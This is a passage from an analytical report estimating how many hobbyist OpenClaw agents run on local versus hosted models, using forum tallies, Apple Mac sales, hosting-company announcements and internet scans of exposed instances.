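Even an exact count of capable machines would only show how many people could run a local model. Some owners of such machines choose hosted models anyway, like the analyst in Forrester's article. Raschka, an expert at setting up local agents, mainly alternates between OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, according to *Using Local Coding Agents*. The person who asked *Who's running local AI workstations in 2026?* (2026) on the forum Hacker News had worked on private language-model systems for three years and kept meeting more people researching local AI than people who had deployed it. The share of capable machines is therefore an upper limit on the share of local models among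 home-hosted agents, and the real share may be far below it.

### Which local models hobbyists name

Forums are much better evidence of which models people choose once they have decided to run one locally. In June 2026 a Hacker News user asked, *Has anyone replaced Claude/GPT with a local model for daily coding?* and drew more than 400 comments. One of the most detailed came from a web developer with a 128 GB Mac Studio who used Qwen3.6 35B to completely redesign a website. The developer compared the model to a junior colleague who needs precise instructions, and Claude Opus to a senior one. The local model often got stuck in loops and made mistakes in the tool requests it used to edit files.

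The investor Tomasz Tunguz and the website TechStackups each tallied this thread. Tunguz (2026), in *5x for Free*, counted how often commenters mentioned each model and program. TechStackups' *Has Anyone Replaced Claude or GPT With a Local Model for Coding?* counted the people who reported trying each one themselves. An AI model drafted the TechStackups article and a person reviewed it, but readers can check the counts because the article lists the commenters behind each number.

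| Model or program | Share of mentions (Tunguz) | People with first-hand experience (TechStackups) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models | 53% (35B 33%, 27B 20%) | 57 |
| Gemma models | In the top four | 18 |
| DeepSeek models | In the top four | 6 |
| Pi, a coding agent | 49% | 20 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent | 45% | 11 |

Counting mentions and counting users both put Qwen far ahead. Only six people ran DeepSeek on their own hardware, but counting mentions makes it look like a popular local model because commenters often brought it up as a hosted model or as one they wished they could fit at home. Counting mentions also makes Pi and OpenCode look almost equal, although nearly twice as many people had used Pi.

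Counting the people who have run each model also gives rarely used models too much weight, because some people try many models that they don't rely on. One commenter, who has a laptop with 128 GB of memory, appears in six of the nine rows of TechStackups' list of models. In the thread, this person says they do more testing than actual work and keep several models around to try now and then.

The question was about coding, so the thread offers limited evidence about personal agents. TechStackups counted four users of Hermes Agent and didn't list OpenClaw. Programmers can also correct a model as they work, while a personal agent may have to run overnight unsupervised, so a model that is good enough for these commenters could still be too unreliable for OpenClaw.

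Members of r/LocalLLaMA hold regular threads on the best local models. Daily News' *Reddit's r/LocalLLaMA Community Surveys Best Local LLMs for August 2026* (2026) describes one that collected members' favourite open-weight models, their hardware and what they used the models for. The thread grouped the answers by memory size, from under 8 GB to over 128 GB. This makes it more useful than a plain ranking, because a recommendation for a 128 GB machine doesn't help someone with a 12 GB card.

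The April thread shows why the sorting matters. According to TokenFeed (2026), members praised GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 and Bonsai, a family of models compressed to about one bit per parameter. Hardly anyone can run GLM-5.1 at home because it has hundreds of billions of parameters. Members discuss such models anyway, and PulseAugur lists a thread on the cheapest hardware that could run GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6. The newsletter Latent Space compiled its own April ranking from r/LocalLLaMA and two similar forums, one of them devoted to role-play. Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 led, followed by GLM and MiniMax. The complete list, *r/localLlama + r/localLLM + r/sillytavernAI preferred models list* (swyxio, 2026), labels some entries as needing heavy hardware or as unrealistic for local use. It also leans strongly towards role-play and creative writing, which Latent Space calls the second most common use of language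 models, so some favourites are probably there for their prose and may be poor at requesting tools.

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026) also ranks Qwen first in local inference and Gemma second. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models on the site to GGUF, a file format used by popular programs for running models at home. Qwen itself published only 54 of them. Total downloads are a poorer guide, because 83 percent are of models with fewer than a billion parameters, which are far too small to run an agent.

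Qwen ranks first in forum comments, a site's usage figures and the work of volunteers, so its lead is the most reliable finding about local models. Evidence about particular versions goes out of date sooner. The June thread was full of praise for Qwen3.6, but later in 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop.

### Why a local-model forum can't show how many agents are local

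A poll on r/LocalLLaMA that asks which local model people run can't show how many agents use local models, because everyone who answers runs one. Asking agent owners whether their model is local or hosted would be better, but a poll on that forum would still overstate the share of local models. People who run local models are far more likely to read the forum and reply than someone who pays for managed hosting and is happy with Claude.

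The size of the error depends on how much more likely. If owners with local models are *k* times as likely to answer the poll as owners with hosted ones, then:

true share = poll share ÷ (poll share + *k* × (1 − poll share))

Suppose that 80 percent of the agent owners who answer say that their model is local.

| How much likelier local users are to answer | True share of local models |
|---|---|
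| Equally likely | 80% |
| 5 times | 44% |
| 20 times | 17% |
| 100 times | 4% |

The same poll result could occur whether most agents run locally or almost none do. More answers wouldn't help, because ten thousand replies from the same forum would have the same bias as one hundred. The poll would be informative only if someone knew the size of that bias, *k*, and measuring *k* would require a sample of agent owners from outside the forum. That sample would itself show what share of agents run locally.

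In the Hacker News thread, DGX Spark and Strix Halo machines make up 15 of the 59 hardware reports that TechStackups counted, or 25 percent. Among the top 100 set-ups on Hugging Face, they make up 1.6 percent. The odds of a set-up being one of these machines are therefore about 21 times as high in the thread, even though Hugging Face members are also AI enthusiasts. Part of this gap is real, because people who run local models need more memory than other computer owners. Another part probably arises because owners of impressive machines enjoy talking about them. AI Local describes a discussion on X in which someone asked what people were really running, since everyone talked as if they had a DGX Spark. One answer was an old Intel MacBook with a budget graphics card, but a reader who owned two Sparks got an enthusiastic reply in capital letters.

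### Mac minis on OpenClaw's Discord server

Members of OpenClaw's Discord server, a chat forum for its users, are closer to the right population, since most have an agent or want one. They most often describe using a Mac mini as a dedicated, always-on computer for the gateway. Several bought an M4 version specifically for OpenClaw because it is quiet and uses little power. Those with an M4 Pro and 48 or 64 GB of memory more often want to run models on it, and some keep the gateway on another computer and use the Mac mini only as a model server. One owner runs OpenClaw on a 2011 Intel Mac mini with Linux, which is practical only because the model can run elsewhere.

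Part of the confusion over what "local" means may come from the minority who do run models on a Mac mini. According to ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, their set-ups led people to assume that an agent and its model work best on one machine.

Discord posts don't give percentages, and they probably make local models look more common than they are, because owners with a complicated local set-up have more to ask about and show off than owners who just paste in an API key. Since a simple gateway is still the most common use, most of these Mac minis probably don't run the agent's model.

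## Reading reports of people buying computers for agents

Sales figures include buyers who never post on a forum, so they avoid some of the bias in Reddit and Discord threads. In 2026, journalists and Apple's own executives linked a shortage of Mac minis to AI agents. But Apple doesn't publish how many Macs it sells or what people buy them for. Estimating how many machines were bought for agents from these reports takes several assumptions, and defensible ones give anything from about 50,000 to 1.4 million.

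### From the January rush to the November results

The rush began in January 2026, when OpenClaw became popular and many of its new users bought a Mac mini to run it. A few months earlier, Apple had been struggling to sell the $599 base model to people replacing an iMac, according to The Next Web's *Claude AI agents are driving record Mac mini demand* (2026). The venture capital firm Sequoia added to the publicity by handing out engraved Mac minis at an OpenClaw event in San Francisco.

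ClawdBytes, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that the Mac mini sold out on the main Chinese e-commerce sites for about 48 hours in March. ClawdBytes isn't very reliable. For example, the report mentions Mac minis with an M4 Max chip, which Apple has never made. Even if the sell-out happened, it may have taken fairly few buyers. A shop with two weeks of stock runs out in under five days if orders triple, whether it normally sells ten machines a day or ten thousand.

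The strongest evidence that agents were driving sales came from Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, on a call with investors on 30 April. According to a transcript published by the Apple news site Six Colors (2026), Cook called the Mac mini and the larger Mac Studio "amazing platforms for AI and agentic tools" and said customers had recognised this faster than Apple predicted. He said supply might take several months to catch up. The Next Web later reported that Cook had blamed supply rather than demand, which is nearly the opposite of what the transcript shows.

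Mac revenue then grew much faster, rising 29 percent to $10.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 June. On that quarter's earnings call, Apple attributed the growth to the MacBook Pro and the MacBook Neo, a low-priced laptop launched in March (transcript in Snell, *One last time, this is Tim*, 2026). On 25 August, Apple replaced both desktops. The new Mac mini has an M6 or M5 Pro chip and the new Mac Studio an M5 Max or M5 Ultra, according to ClawBeat's *Apple announces new Mac Mini and Mac Studio models with AI upgrades* (2026), an AI-written summary of a CNBC report.

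Apple's latest results, released on 2 November, show that Mac revenue rose 23.7 percent in the September quarter (Tsai, *Apple's Q4 2026 Results*, 2026). John Ternus, Cook's successor, said that Apple had never sold more Macs in a financial year. *Apple Announces a New Mac Sales Record* (MacRumors, 2026) calls this all the more impressive because several models had been in short supply.

The table shows how much Apple's Mac revenue grew in each quarter from a year earlier. The March figures come from MacRumors' *Apple's Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The September revenue is calculated from the growth rate and the previous year's $8.7 billion, which appears in AllMind AI's *AAPL Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

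| Quarter ending in | Mac revenue | Growth on the year before | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $8.4 billion | 6% | $0.5 billion |
| June 2026 | $10.4 billion | 29% | $2.3 billion |
| September 2026 | $10.8 billion | 23.7% | $2.1 billion |
| All three | $29.6 billion | | $4.9 billion |

The timing doesn't fit a simple story in which agents drove Mac sales. The January rush and the Chinese sell-out both fell in the March quarter, which had by far the slowest growth. Mac revenue that quarter did beat the $8.16 billion that analysts expected, according to Wccftech's *Apple Q2 2026 Earnings*. The extra $0.24 billion equals the price of about 400,000 Mac minis at $599, but the MacBook Neo went on sale in the same quarter and sold out, so it probably accounts for much of the difference. Growth rose sharply in the first full quarter of Neo sales.

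The annual record doesn't point to desktops either. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) reports that in November Apple's executives again named the MacBook Pro and the Neo as the main drivers.

### Why the shelves were empty

By May, the Mac mini and Mac Studio had been sold out across the United States for weeks, and the wait for a base Mac mini was months long. A long wait shows that orders exceed supply, but not whether orders rose or supply fell.

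Limited chip supply and unexpectedly high demand both contributed to the Mac shortage. Apple designs its own chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Cook said in April that the main limit was TSMC's capacity for advanced chips, not memory, and that Apple had "under-called the demand". Six Colors points out that Apple had no quick way to get more chips. In July, Cook again mainly blamed Apple's own forecast, and said iPhones and Macs were both selling much better than expected. Both products need the same advanced chip production, so a popular iPhone can make a Mac mini harder to buy.

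AI data centres compete for the chip production and memory that Macs need. MacRumors notes that TSMC makes AI chips with the same process it uses for Apple's iPhone chips. Data centres also buy much of the world's memory, which has raised its price. AI can therefore cause a shortage of Mac minis even if nobody buys one for an agent.

The Mac mini shortages reported in April and November had different main causes. In July, just after Apple raised the prices of Macs and iPads, Cook described memory prices as a "hundred-year flood". *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Apple expected severe shortages to affect sales for months. By November, TSMC's newest production lines had eased the chip problem, but memory was still scarce, and Apple expected Macs to remain in short supply through the holidays.

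Three other causes are harder to measure. Shops often let stocks of an old model run down before a new one arrives, and Apple replaced the Mac mini four months after Cook's statement. Resellers may buy scarce machines to sell at a higher price, so some of the computers sold may not yet have reached anyone who wants to use them. News of a shortage can also make people buy sooner. One reader commenting on MacRumors' April article advised others to "get your silicon while you can".

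Cook's statement is still good evidence that AI increased demand for desktops. Apple can see its own orders, and companies rarely tell investors that they misjudged their customers. But "AI and agentic tools" covers more than hobbyist agents, including Mac minis used in offices and software laboratories. On the same call, Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, gave the AI company Perplexity, which chose the Mac for building business assistants, as an example of agentic use. Apple also had a reason to emphasise AI, since critics had mocked it for two years for falling behind.

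### What buyers wanted a Mac mini for

People who buy a Mac mini for an agent tend to give the same few reasons. They want to keep the agent off their main computer, which is sensible for a program that by default runs commands without asking. They also want a quiet machine that can stay on all night, and they want the agent to use Apple's own apps, such as iMessage. One owner guessed that "probably 90%" of such buyers know that a cheaper machine would do. That guess fits these reasons, because buyers can value convenience and Apple's apps without believing that the agent needs so much computing power.

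A Mac mini provides isolation, silence and iMessage whether the model runs on it or at Anthropic, so these reasons for buying one don't show where the model runs. The amount of memory is a better hint. The base Mac mini has only 16 GB for a local model, so its buyer probably relies on a hosted one.

The Next Web's main example fits this pattern. Tyler Cadwell, who sells engraved glassware in Arizona, takes a Mac mini on drives through the canyons, connected to a battery and a satellite internet terminal. Etchie, the OpenClaw agent on it, writes code, answers customers' emails and tracks stock. It uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which cost a few hundred dollars a month. The article's technical explanation for the Mac mini's popularity is Apple's unified memory, which makes local models cheaper to run, but Cadwell's agent doesn't use that advantage.

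ClawdBytes has a similar inconsistency. It says the Mac mini sold out in China because it can run models without the cloud. But its estimate of an agent's cost, over 10,000 yuan (about $1,380), includes API credits, which an owner who runs only local models doesn't need.

### Mac Studio and high-memory orders

Orders for machines with a lot of memory are better evidence that people run models locally. The gateway needs very little memory, so an owner who pays for 256 GB must have another use for it, most likely running a large model. In July, Cook made the same distinction when he described the Mac mini as a platform for agentic AI and the Mac Studio as a machine that customers link in clusters "to run frontier-class models locally".

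These machines were also scarce. In early April, Forrester's analyst was looking for hardware and found that a Mac Studio with 256 GB had a wait of about five months and that Apple had stopped selling the 512 GB version. The Next Web reported that in May, 64 GB and 96 GB machines were particularly hard to find and Apple had removed some high-memory versions from its shop.

The shortage of memory makes this evidence weaker than it looks. A 256 GB Mac Studio uses as much memory as sixteen 16 GB Mac minis, so a company short of memory has a reason to cut the largest machines whether or not many people want them. Cook's explanation in April was about chips, but Apple was already paying more for memory. People who buy high-memory machines also include video editors, software companies and researchers who have no personal agent. The analyst who found the five-month wait ended up using a hosted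 model, so interest in a large machine doesn't always lead to a local agent.

The August models may make the distinction between the two desktops less clear. According to ClawBeat, the Mac mini with an M5 Pro chip processes prompts 8.5 times faster than older Pro versions, which shortens the wait before a local agent starts to answer. A Mac mini with a Pro chip and 48 GB or more is now a plausible computer for a local agent, while the base model is still mostly a host. Future sales reports would be much more useful if they counted these two configurations separately.

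### How many agent hosts the extra sales could represent

The $4.9 billion in extra Mac revenue gives a way to estimate the number of agent hosts:

extra agent hosts = extra revenue × share spent on Mac minis and Mac Studios × share of those bought for hobbyist agents ÷ average price

Apple publishes only the first of these numbers. If all the extra money had gone on $599 Mac minis for agents, it would have bought 8.2 million. The actual number is far lower, because Apple says the growth came mainly from laptops. The table uses two sets of more reasonable assumptions.

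| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $4.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Share spent on Mac minis and Mac Studios | 5% | 25% |
| Share of those bought for hobbyist agents | 20% | 80% |
| Average price | $1,000 | $700 |
| Extra agent hosts | 49,000 | 1.4 million |

The $700 price assumes that most buyers chose the base model or one close to it. The $1,000 price is about what a Mac mini with an M4 Pro chip cost in China, according to ClawdBytes. The two shares are judgements. The 25 percent share for desktops is generous, because Apple credits its laptops and had too few desktops to sell. The 80 percent share would mean that businesses, developers and people who just wanted a new computer made up only a fifth of the extra buyers.

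The low case is a lot of machines but a small share of Apple's sales. Pinellas County Schools in Florida is moving 25,000 students to the MacBook Neo, which is about half as many machines as in the low case. At an assumed average price of $1,300, Apple sold about 23 million Macs in the three quarters. In the low case, about one in 460 of those Macs was an extra desktop bought for a hobbyist's agent. In the high case, it was about one in 16, which seems too many.

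The high estimate is almost 29 times the low one. Uncertainty about the desktops' share accounts for a factor of five, buyers' motives for a factor of four, and price for only 1.4. Apple could remove the largest source of error by publishing Mac mini sales, and a survey of recent buyers would best reduce the second largest. If a single figure is necessary, the geometric mean of the two estimates is about 260,000, but it is only as well supported as the assumptions behind it.

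Several things would lower the estimate. Apple raised its prices in late June, so part of the September quarter's growth came from higher Mac prices. If those prices rose by 5 percent on average, that would explain about $0.5 billion, or 25 percent, of the extra revenue. Exchange rates added about 2.5 percentage points to the company's growth in the March quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Apple Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. If they helped Macs equally, underlying Mac growth was 3.5 percent, not 6. Some buyers will also have lost interest. If half of the agents have since stopped, the range falls to about 25,000 to 700,000.

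The shortage has the opposite effect, making extra sales an undercount of agent hosts. Suppose Apple could make no more Mac minis than the year before, and agent owners bought half of them. Extra sales would be zero because those owners would have replaced other buyers, yet hundreds of thousands of Mac minis might be running agents. An estimate based on all desktop sales avoids this problem. If Mac minis and Mac Studios made up 4 percent of the 23 million Macs, and half of those desktops went to agent owners, there would be about 460,000 agent hosts. This is inside the range, but both percentages are assumptions.

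Neither method includes people who already owned a Mac or bought one second-hand. The Bloomberg article on which The Next Web based its report has the closest thing to a count of people. It describes Cadwell as one of several thousand small-business owners who have made similar calculations. That number is far below the low case, but it covers only small-business owners.

### Mini PCs, graphics cards and ready-made agent boxes

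For other hardware, the evidence is mostly product launches and individual stories. A few hundred thousand mini PCs bought for agents would not be noticeable in overall PC sales, because the market is shrinking by millions of machines. In May, The Next Web reported a forecast by the market researcher IDC that worldwide PC shipments would fall 11.3 percent in 2026, partly because of the memory shortage.

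Sales of ready-made agent boxes would be the easiest to interpret. Someone who buys Beelink's SER10 Max, which comes with OpenClaw installed, very probably wants an agent, so its sales would be nearly a direct count of new agent hosts. They would be weaker evidence of where the models run, since an owner may use a hosted model as well as the one supplied.

NVIDIA's DGX Spark, by contrast, is built to run AI models, so a buyer almost certainly wants to run them locally but may not have a personal agent. Hugging Face's count of Sparks therefore doesn't show how many owners have one.

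Used graphics cards barely appear in sales data. When a gamer sells an RTX 3090 to someone who wants to run a local agent, NVIDIA records no sale, and even a known resale may have been for games. Many people who run agents buy no new hardware. Forrester's analyst switched to a hosted model first and left open the possibility of later buying a mini PC with one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Sales figures also miss agents that run on an old laptop or Raspberry Pi the owner already had. Sales reports therefore make Macs look more dominant among home-hosted agents than they are, because people talk about buying a new Mac mini but rarely about plugging in an old PC.

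## Estimating how many agents run on rented servers

Sales figures don't count owners who rented a server and bought nothing. Hosting companies have announced how many customers installed OpenClaw on their servers, and security companies scan the internet for copies that strangers can reach. Together, their figures suggest that very roughly 120,000 to 500,000 agents ran on rented servers in mid-2026. The share of all agents that ran on rented servers is much harder to estimate, because scans find servers in data centres far more easily than computers behind household routers.

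### What owners rent

DigitalOcean, an American company that rents small servers to developers, offers OpenClaw as a one-click install. The customer gets a Linux server with the program, a firewall and a web dashboard already set up. In its documentation, the company suggests 4 GB of memory and two processor cores for personal use, 8 GB for a small team and 32 GB for more than 50 users. The cheapest version costs $12 a month.

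Hostinger's *8 best OpenClaw VPS hosting providers in 2026* compares the competition. Hostinger sells OpenClaw hosting and puts itself first, so the ranking is advertising, but the prices give a fair idea of the market. They are in rupees, converted here at 83 to the dollar:

| Plan | Type | Memory | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contabo Cloud VPS 10 | VPS | 8 GB | $4 |
| Hetzner CX23 | VPS | 4 GB | $4 |
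| LumaDock Starter | VPS | 4 GB | $6 |
| OVHcloud VPS-2 | VPS | 12 GB | $10 |
| DigitalOcean, recommended size | VPS | 4 GB | $24 |
| xCloud | Managed | Not given | $24 |

Managed hosting can cost less than renting a VPS. Hostinger charges $5.99 a month for its managed plan and $8.99 for OpenClaw on a VPS. The model often costs more than either, at about $20 to $60 a month for moderate use by Hostinger's estimate.

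Most of these servers are too small for a useful local model, and the set-up steps also direct customers to hosted ones. DigitalOcean's installer asks them to choose OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenRouter or DigitalOcean's own service, Gradient, and then paste in an API key. Hostinger lets them connect a ChatGPT subscription, buy its AI credits or use their own key. Tencent Cloud's *Lighthouse OpenClaw* (2026) explains how to link the server to Tencent's own plan for hosted models. Customers can rent more memory to run a local model on a VPS, and Hostinger advises at least 16 GB, but the model would be slow because ordinary VPS plans don't include a graphics processor.

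### What hosting companies have announced

DigitalOcean's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, told investors in February 2026 that customers had created nearly 30,000 one-click OpenClaw servers within days of the launch, as well as thousands of other deployments. MarketBeat's summary of the call describes the 30,000 servers as having graphics processors, which would let many of them run local models, but this is probably a mistake. Srinivasan mentioned such servers earlier in the call as one way to run OpenClaw, but not when he gave the count. The example in DigitalOcean's documentation creates an ordinary server with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory.

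Tencent's number is larger. According to Sun (2026), more than 100,000 people were using OpenClaw on Lighthouse, Tencent's line of small cloud servers, by 10 March. China Innovation Watch gives the same figure and adds that Alibaba, Baidu, JD and ByteDance's Volcano Engine also launched one-click installs within weeks.

These two companies therefore had about 130,000 OpenClaw customers or servers in the program's first few months. Many of those agents probably didn't last. DigitalOcean bills by the second and gives new customers about $200 of credit, so people could try OpenClaw and delete it without paying. Both companies also had a reason to publicise a large number, because they were marketing themselves as places to run agents. However, the total leaves out every other host, including Alibaba and Hetzner.

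### What internet scans count

A scan sends a request to every public address on the internet and checks whether the reply looks like OpenClaw's control panel. It finds only the copies that respond to requests from the public internet, although most of those still require a password or token. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, a company that scans the internet continuously, reports that exposed copies rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in the last week of January 2026.

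Later counts differ widely, partly because scans check different ports, the numbered entry points on a computer. OpenClaw's default port is 18789, but *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, found only 47 percent of about 17,500 copies there. Most of the others were on ports 80 and 443, which ordinary websites use.

CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives one of the most detailed counts. It used Censys data to find 63,070 live copies of OpenClaw on 31 March, but the query covered only the default port and three others near it. If Hunt.io's proportions still held, the total on all ports would have been about 133,000. CyberDesserts compares its count with the 135,000 that the security company SecurityScorecard reported for February and concludes that exposure fell by 53 percent, but much of that fall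 could come from the narrow query.

Scanners also count different things. An earlier SecurityScorecard count found 40,214 copies, as Techzine reported, at 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The security company Bitsight counted more than 30,000, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, but that total includes every copy it saw over 13 days, even those that had disappeared by the end.

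*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) repeats a figure of more than 500,000 exposed copies in late March, about eight times the CyberDesserts count for the same period. Missing ports would explain only a factor of two, so it's safer to leave this figure out of any estimate.

The most recent counts are lower. Bitsight's page on OpenClaw listed about 95,800 observations in one version from mid-2026 and about 70,200 in a later one. ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Axios report, gives a Censys count of more than 54,000 exposed control panels in October.

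| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Exposed copies |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 3 February | Hunt.io | About 17,500 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, then 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys, through CyberDesserts | 63,070 |
| Middle of the year | Bitsight | About 95,800 |
| Somewhat later | Bitsight | About 70,200 |
| October | Censys | More than 54,000 |

The two Bitsight figures are the best evidence of a decline, because the same company produced both. But fewer exposed copies may not mean fewer agents. As CyberDesserts points out, when an owner closes the port, the agent drops out of the count but keeps running.

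### Correcting for the agents that scans miss

In the earlier version of its page, Bitsight placed 94.3 percent of the copies it could assign to an industry on technology companies' networks and 3.9 percent on telecoms companies' networks. In the later version, the figures are 94.6 and 3.8 percent. The technology group consists largely of cloud and hosting companies, and telecoms networks are the page's closest category to home internet connections. At face value, the figures mean that almost nobody runs an agent at home. They cover only the host's location, not the model.

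Internet scans can't be taken at face value because they find agents on rented servers more easily than agents on home computers. DigitalOcean's one-click install puts the dashboard at the server's public address, where any scanner can find it. A home router normally blocks incoming connections unless the owner opens a port. Censys says OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from its own machine, while SecurityScorecard found that it accepts them from the whole network, but the router blocks outside connections in either case. The owner also has little reason to open a port, because the gateway makes an outgoing connection to WhatsApp or Telegram and receives messages through it.

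Some rented servers are hidden too. Akamai's quickstart for OpenClaw sets up a firewall that lets only the owner log in. Censys says many owners reportedly use Cloudflare Tunnel, which lets them reach the agent without exposing it.

If a cloud install is *k* times as likely to be visible as a home install, then:

true cloud-to-home ratio = observed cloud-to-home ratio ÷ *k*

Bitsight observed about 24 cloud installs for every home install (94.31 ÷ 3.94). If *k* is 20, the true ratio would be 1.2 to 1, and 54 percent of agents would be in the cloud.

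The value of *k* depends on what share of each kind of install scans can see, and for cloud installs this can be estimated using the hosts' announcements. Hunt.io looked up the owners of 2,500 addresses with exposed copies and found that 35.2 percent belonged to DigitalOcean. If that share held for all 17,500 copies, DigitalOcean would host about 6,200, roughly a fifth of the 30,000 servers its customers created. CyberDesserts found about 14,000 copies at Tencent, or 14 for every 100 of the 100,000 people on Lighthouse.

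If scans detect a fifth of agents on rented servers, the 70,486 copies that Bitsight found on technology networks represent about 350,000. Using both versions of Bitsight's page and both visibility rates gives a range of about 250,000 to 500,000. These are probably overestimates, because some customers will have deleted their servers before the scans. If half had done so, the visible share would double and the range would fall to about 120,000 to 250,000.

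No one has measured the visibility of home installs directly. It is possible, however, to work out how many home agents there would have to be for each value of *k*, assuming that scans see a fifth of rented agents:

| *k* | Share of agents in the cloud | Home agents this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 74,000 |
| 20 | 54% | 295,000 |
| 50 | 32% | 737,000 |

The estimate from Apple's sales, 49,000 to 1.4 million extra desktops bought for agents, includes all three rows. Its middle value of about 260,000 is closest to the second. The true number could be higher, because the estimate covers only new Macs, or lower if many owners have since stopped running agents. A factor of 5 looks too small, because it would mean only 74,000 home agents worldwide, on all types of machine. A factor between 20 and 50 seems most realistic, but it is based on the sales estimate and is no better supported.

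The observed ratio is uncertain as well. Phone companies also rent out servers, so some copies on telecoms networks may not be in homes. Hunt.io classified networks more finely and found only 20 of its 2,500 addresses on internet providers' networks, a ratio of about 123 to 1. With *k* = 20, this would put 86 percent of agents in the cloud. The observed ratio could instead be too high, because Bitsight's industry figures cover only about 74,700 of its 95,800 observations. If a tenth of the missing 21,000 were in homes, the same *k* would put 41 percent of agents in the cloud. Directly comparing the estimated numbers of agents on rented servers and in homes avoids both problems, because it doesn't use the telecoms figure.

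### China and the rest of the world

Three Chinese cloud companies hosted half of the world's exposed copies in the CyberDesserts count. Tencent had about 14,000, Alibaba 12,000 and Baidu 5,400, so each could suspend thousands of agents. They reached these numbers by marketing OpenClaw heavily. Tencent, for example, offered its customers a five-minute install and discounted tokens.

The country figures are less lopsided, partly because Chinese companies also have data centres abroad. SecurityScorecard found 45 percent of exposed copies on Alibaba Cloud but only 37 percent in China. According to Bitsight, China's share was 38 percent in the earlier version of its page and 30 percent in the later one:

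| Country | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36,350 | 21,241 | −42% |
| United States | 22,449 | 20,417 | −9% |
| Singapore | 7,869 | 5,604 | −29% |
| Germany | 6,040 | 4,511 | −25% |

China accounts for well over half of the worldwide decline. Many people who rented a cheap server during the spring craze may have lost interest, or they or their hosts may have closed the port. A scan would show the same decline in either case, but only the first would reduce the number of agents.

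Chinese owners also run agents on their own computers, despite China's cloud-heavy figures. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 1,000 people queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen in March for engineers to install OpenClaw on their laptops. Tencent also makes QClaw, a version for home users who have never used a command line. Almost none of these installs would appear in a scan. Many wouldn't count as persistent agents either, because the program stops when the owner closes the laptop.

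Most visible copies in other countries also run in the cloud, as they do in China. Hunt.io found 1,852 of its 2,500 addresses outside China, and at most 20 of those were on internet providers' networks. DigitalOcean alone had 880. Chinese owners mostly rent from the country's largest technology companies, while owners elsewhere use DigitalOcean, Hetzner, Oracle, Google and many smaller hosts.

### Exposed Ollama servers

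Scans for Ollama, the local-model program, find a far larger share of machines on home networks than the 3.9 percent Bitsight found for OpenClaw. *Silent Brothers*, a study that security researchers at SentinelLABS published with Censys in January 2026, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Telecoms networks of the kind that serve homes accounted for 56 percent of them. When SentinelLABS sorted the same hosts into broader groups, the largest cloud companies had 32 percent and telecoms and residential networks another 32 percent. Independent hosting companies, universities and hosts that SentinelLABS couldn't classify made up the rest.

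The comparison shows that scans can find home computers when their owners have a reason to open a port. Someone with a powerful graphics card at home may open a port, which is easy but unsafe, to use a model running on it from a laptop elsewhere. An OpenClaw owner has less need to do this because they can message the agent on WhatsApp. This supports a high value of *k* for OpenClaw, but it isn't enough to estimate the number.

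The count of 175,108 also overstates how many hosts run Ollama at any one time, and what share of them are on home connections, because many home connections change address and a scanner counts each new address as a new host. A household that got a new address every week would appear as about 40 hosts over the study. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year of almost daily scans. Of the 152,137 addresses found, 26 percent appeared on just one day, and only 16,059 were live on the last day, 13 February 2026. The five networks with the most activity all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. SentinelLABS likewise found that a core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of its observations and behaved more like cloud services.

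More than 48 percent of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study offered tool-calling, which an agent's model needs. SentinelLABS treats this as a sign that owners are connecting the models to other software. It is weak evidence of agents, since a host may offer tool-calling only because its owner downloaded a model that supports it. Most of the models were also small. The most common size, on 26 percent of hosts, was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which testers consider marginal at best for OpenClaw. A better estimate of how many exposed hosts could serve a persistent agent is 5,000, the number that had high capability and averaged 87 percent uptime, though many of those probably serve websites or company software instead.

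Llama models were the most common, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. On the forums, Qwen leads, but SentinelLABS collected its data in 2025, before the releases that forum members were praising in 2026. Owners may also leave old models in place. Xu and colleagues found that between 0.4 and 2.9 percent of hosts with known security flaws ever upgraded the program itself.

Two weeks after the number of exposed OpenClaw copies jumped in January, the number of live Ollama hosts was still below its April 2025 peak. If many of the new owners had rented servers to run their own models, some would probably have left Ollama open to the internet, as they did OpenClaw. This is only weak evidence that most of them chose hosted models, because a model used only by an agent on the same machine needs no open port.

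## Reading router data to see which hosted models agents use

Most owners probably use a hosted model. The most detailed public evidence about which one comes from OpenRouter, which publishes how many tokens each program sends to each model. In early December 2026, eight of the ten models that OpenClaw used most on OpenRouter came from Chinese companies, and none was a Claude model. In May, four Claude models had handled almost a quarter of the tokens on a similar list. But these figures cover only one router, and a model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of agents.

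### What OpenRouter counts

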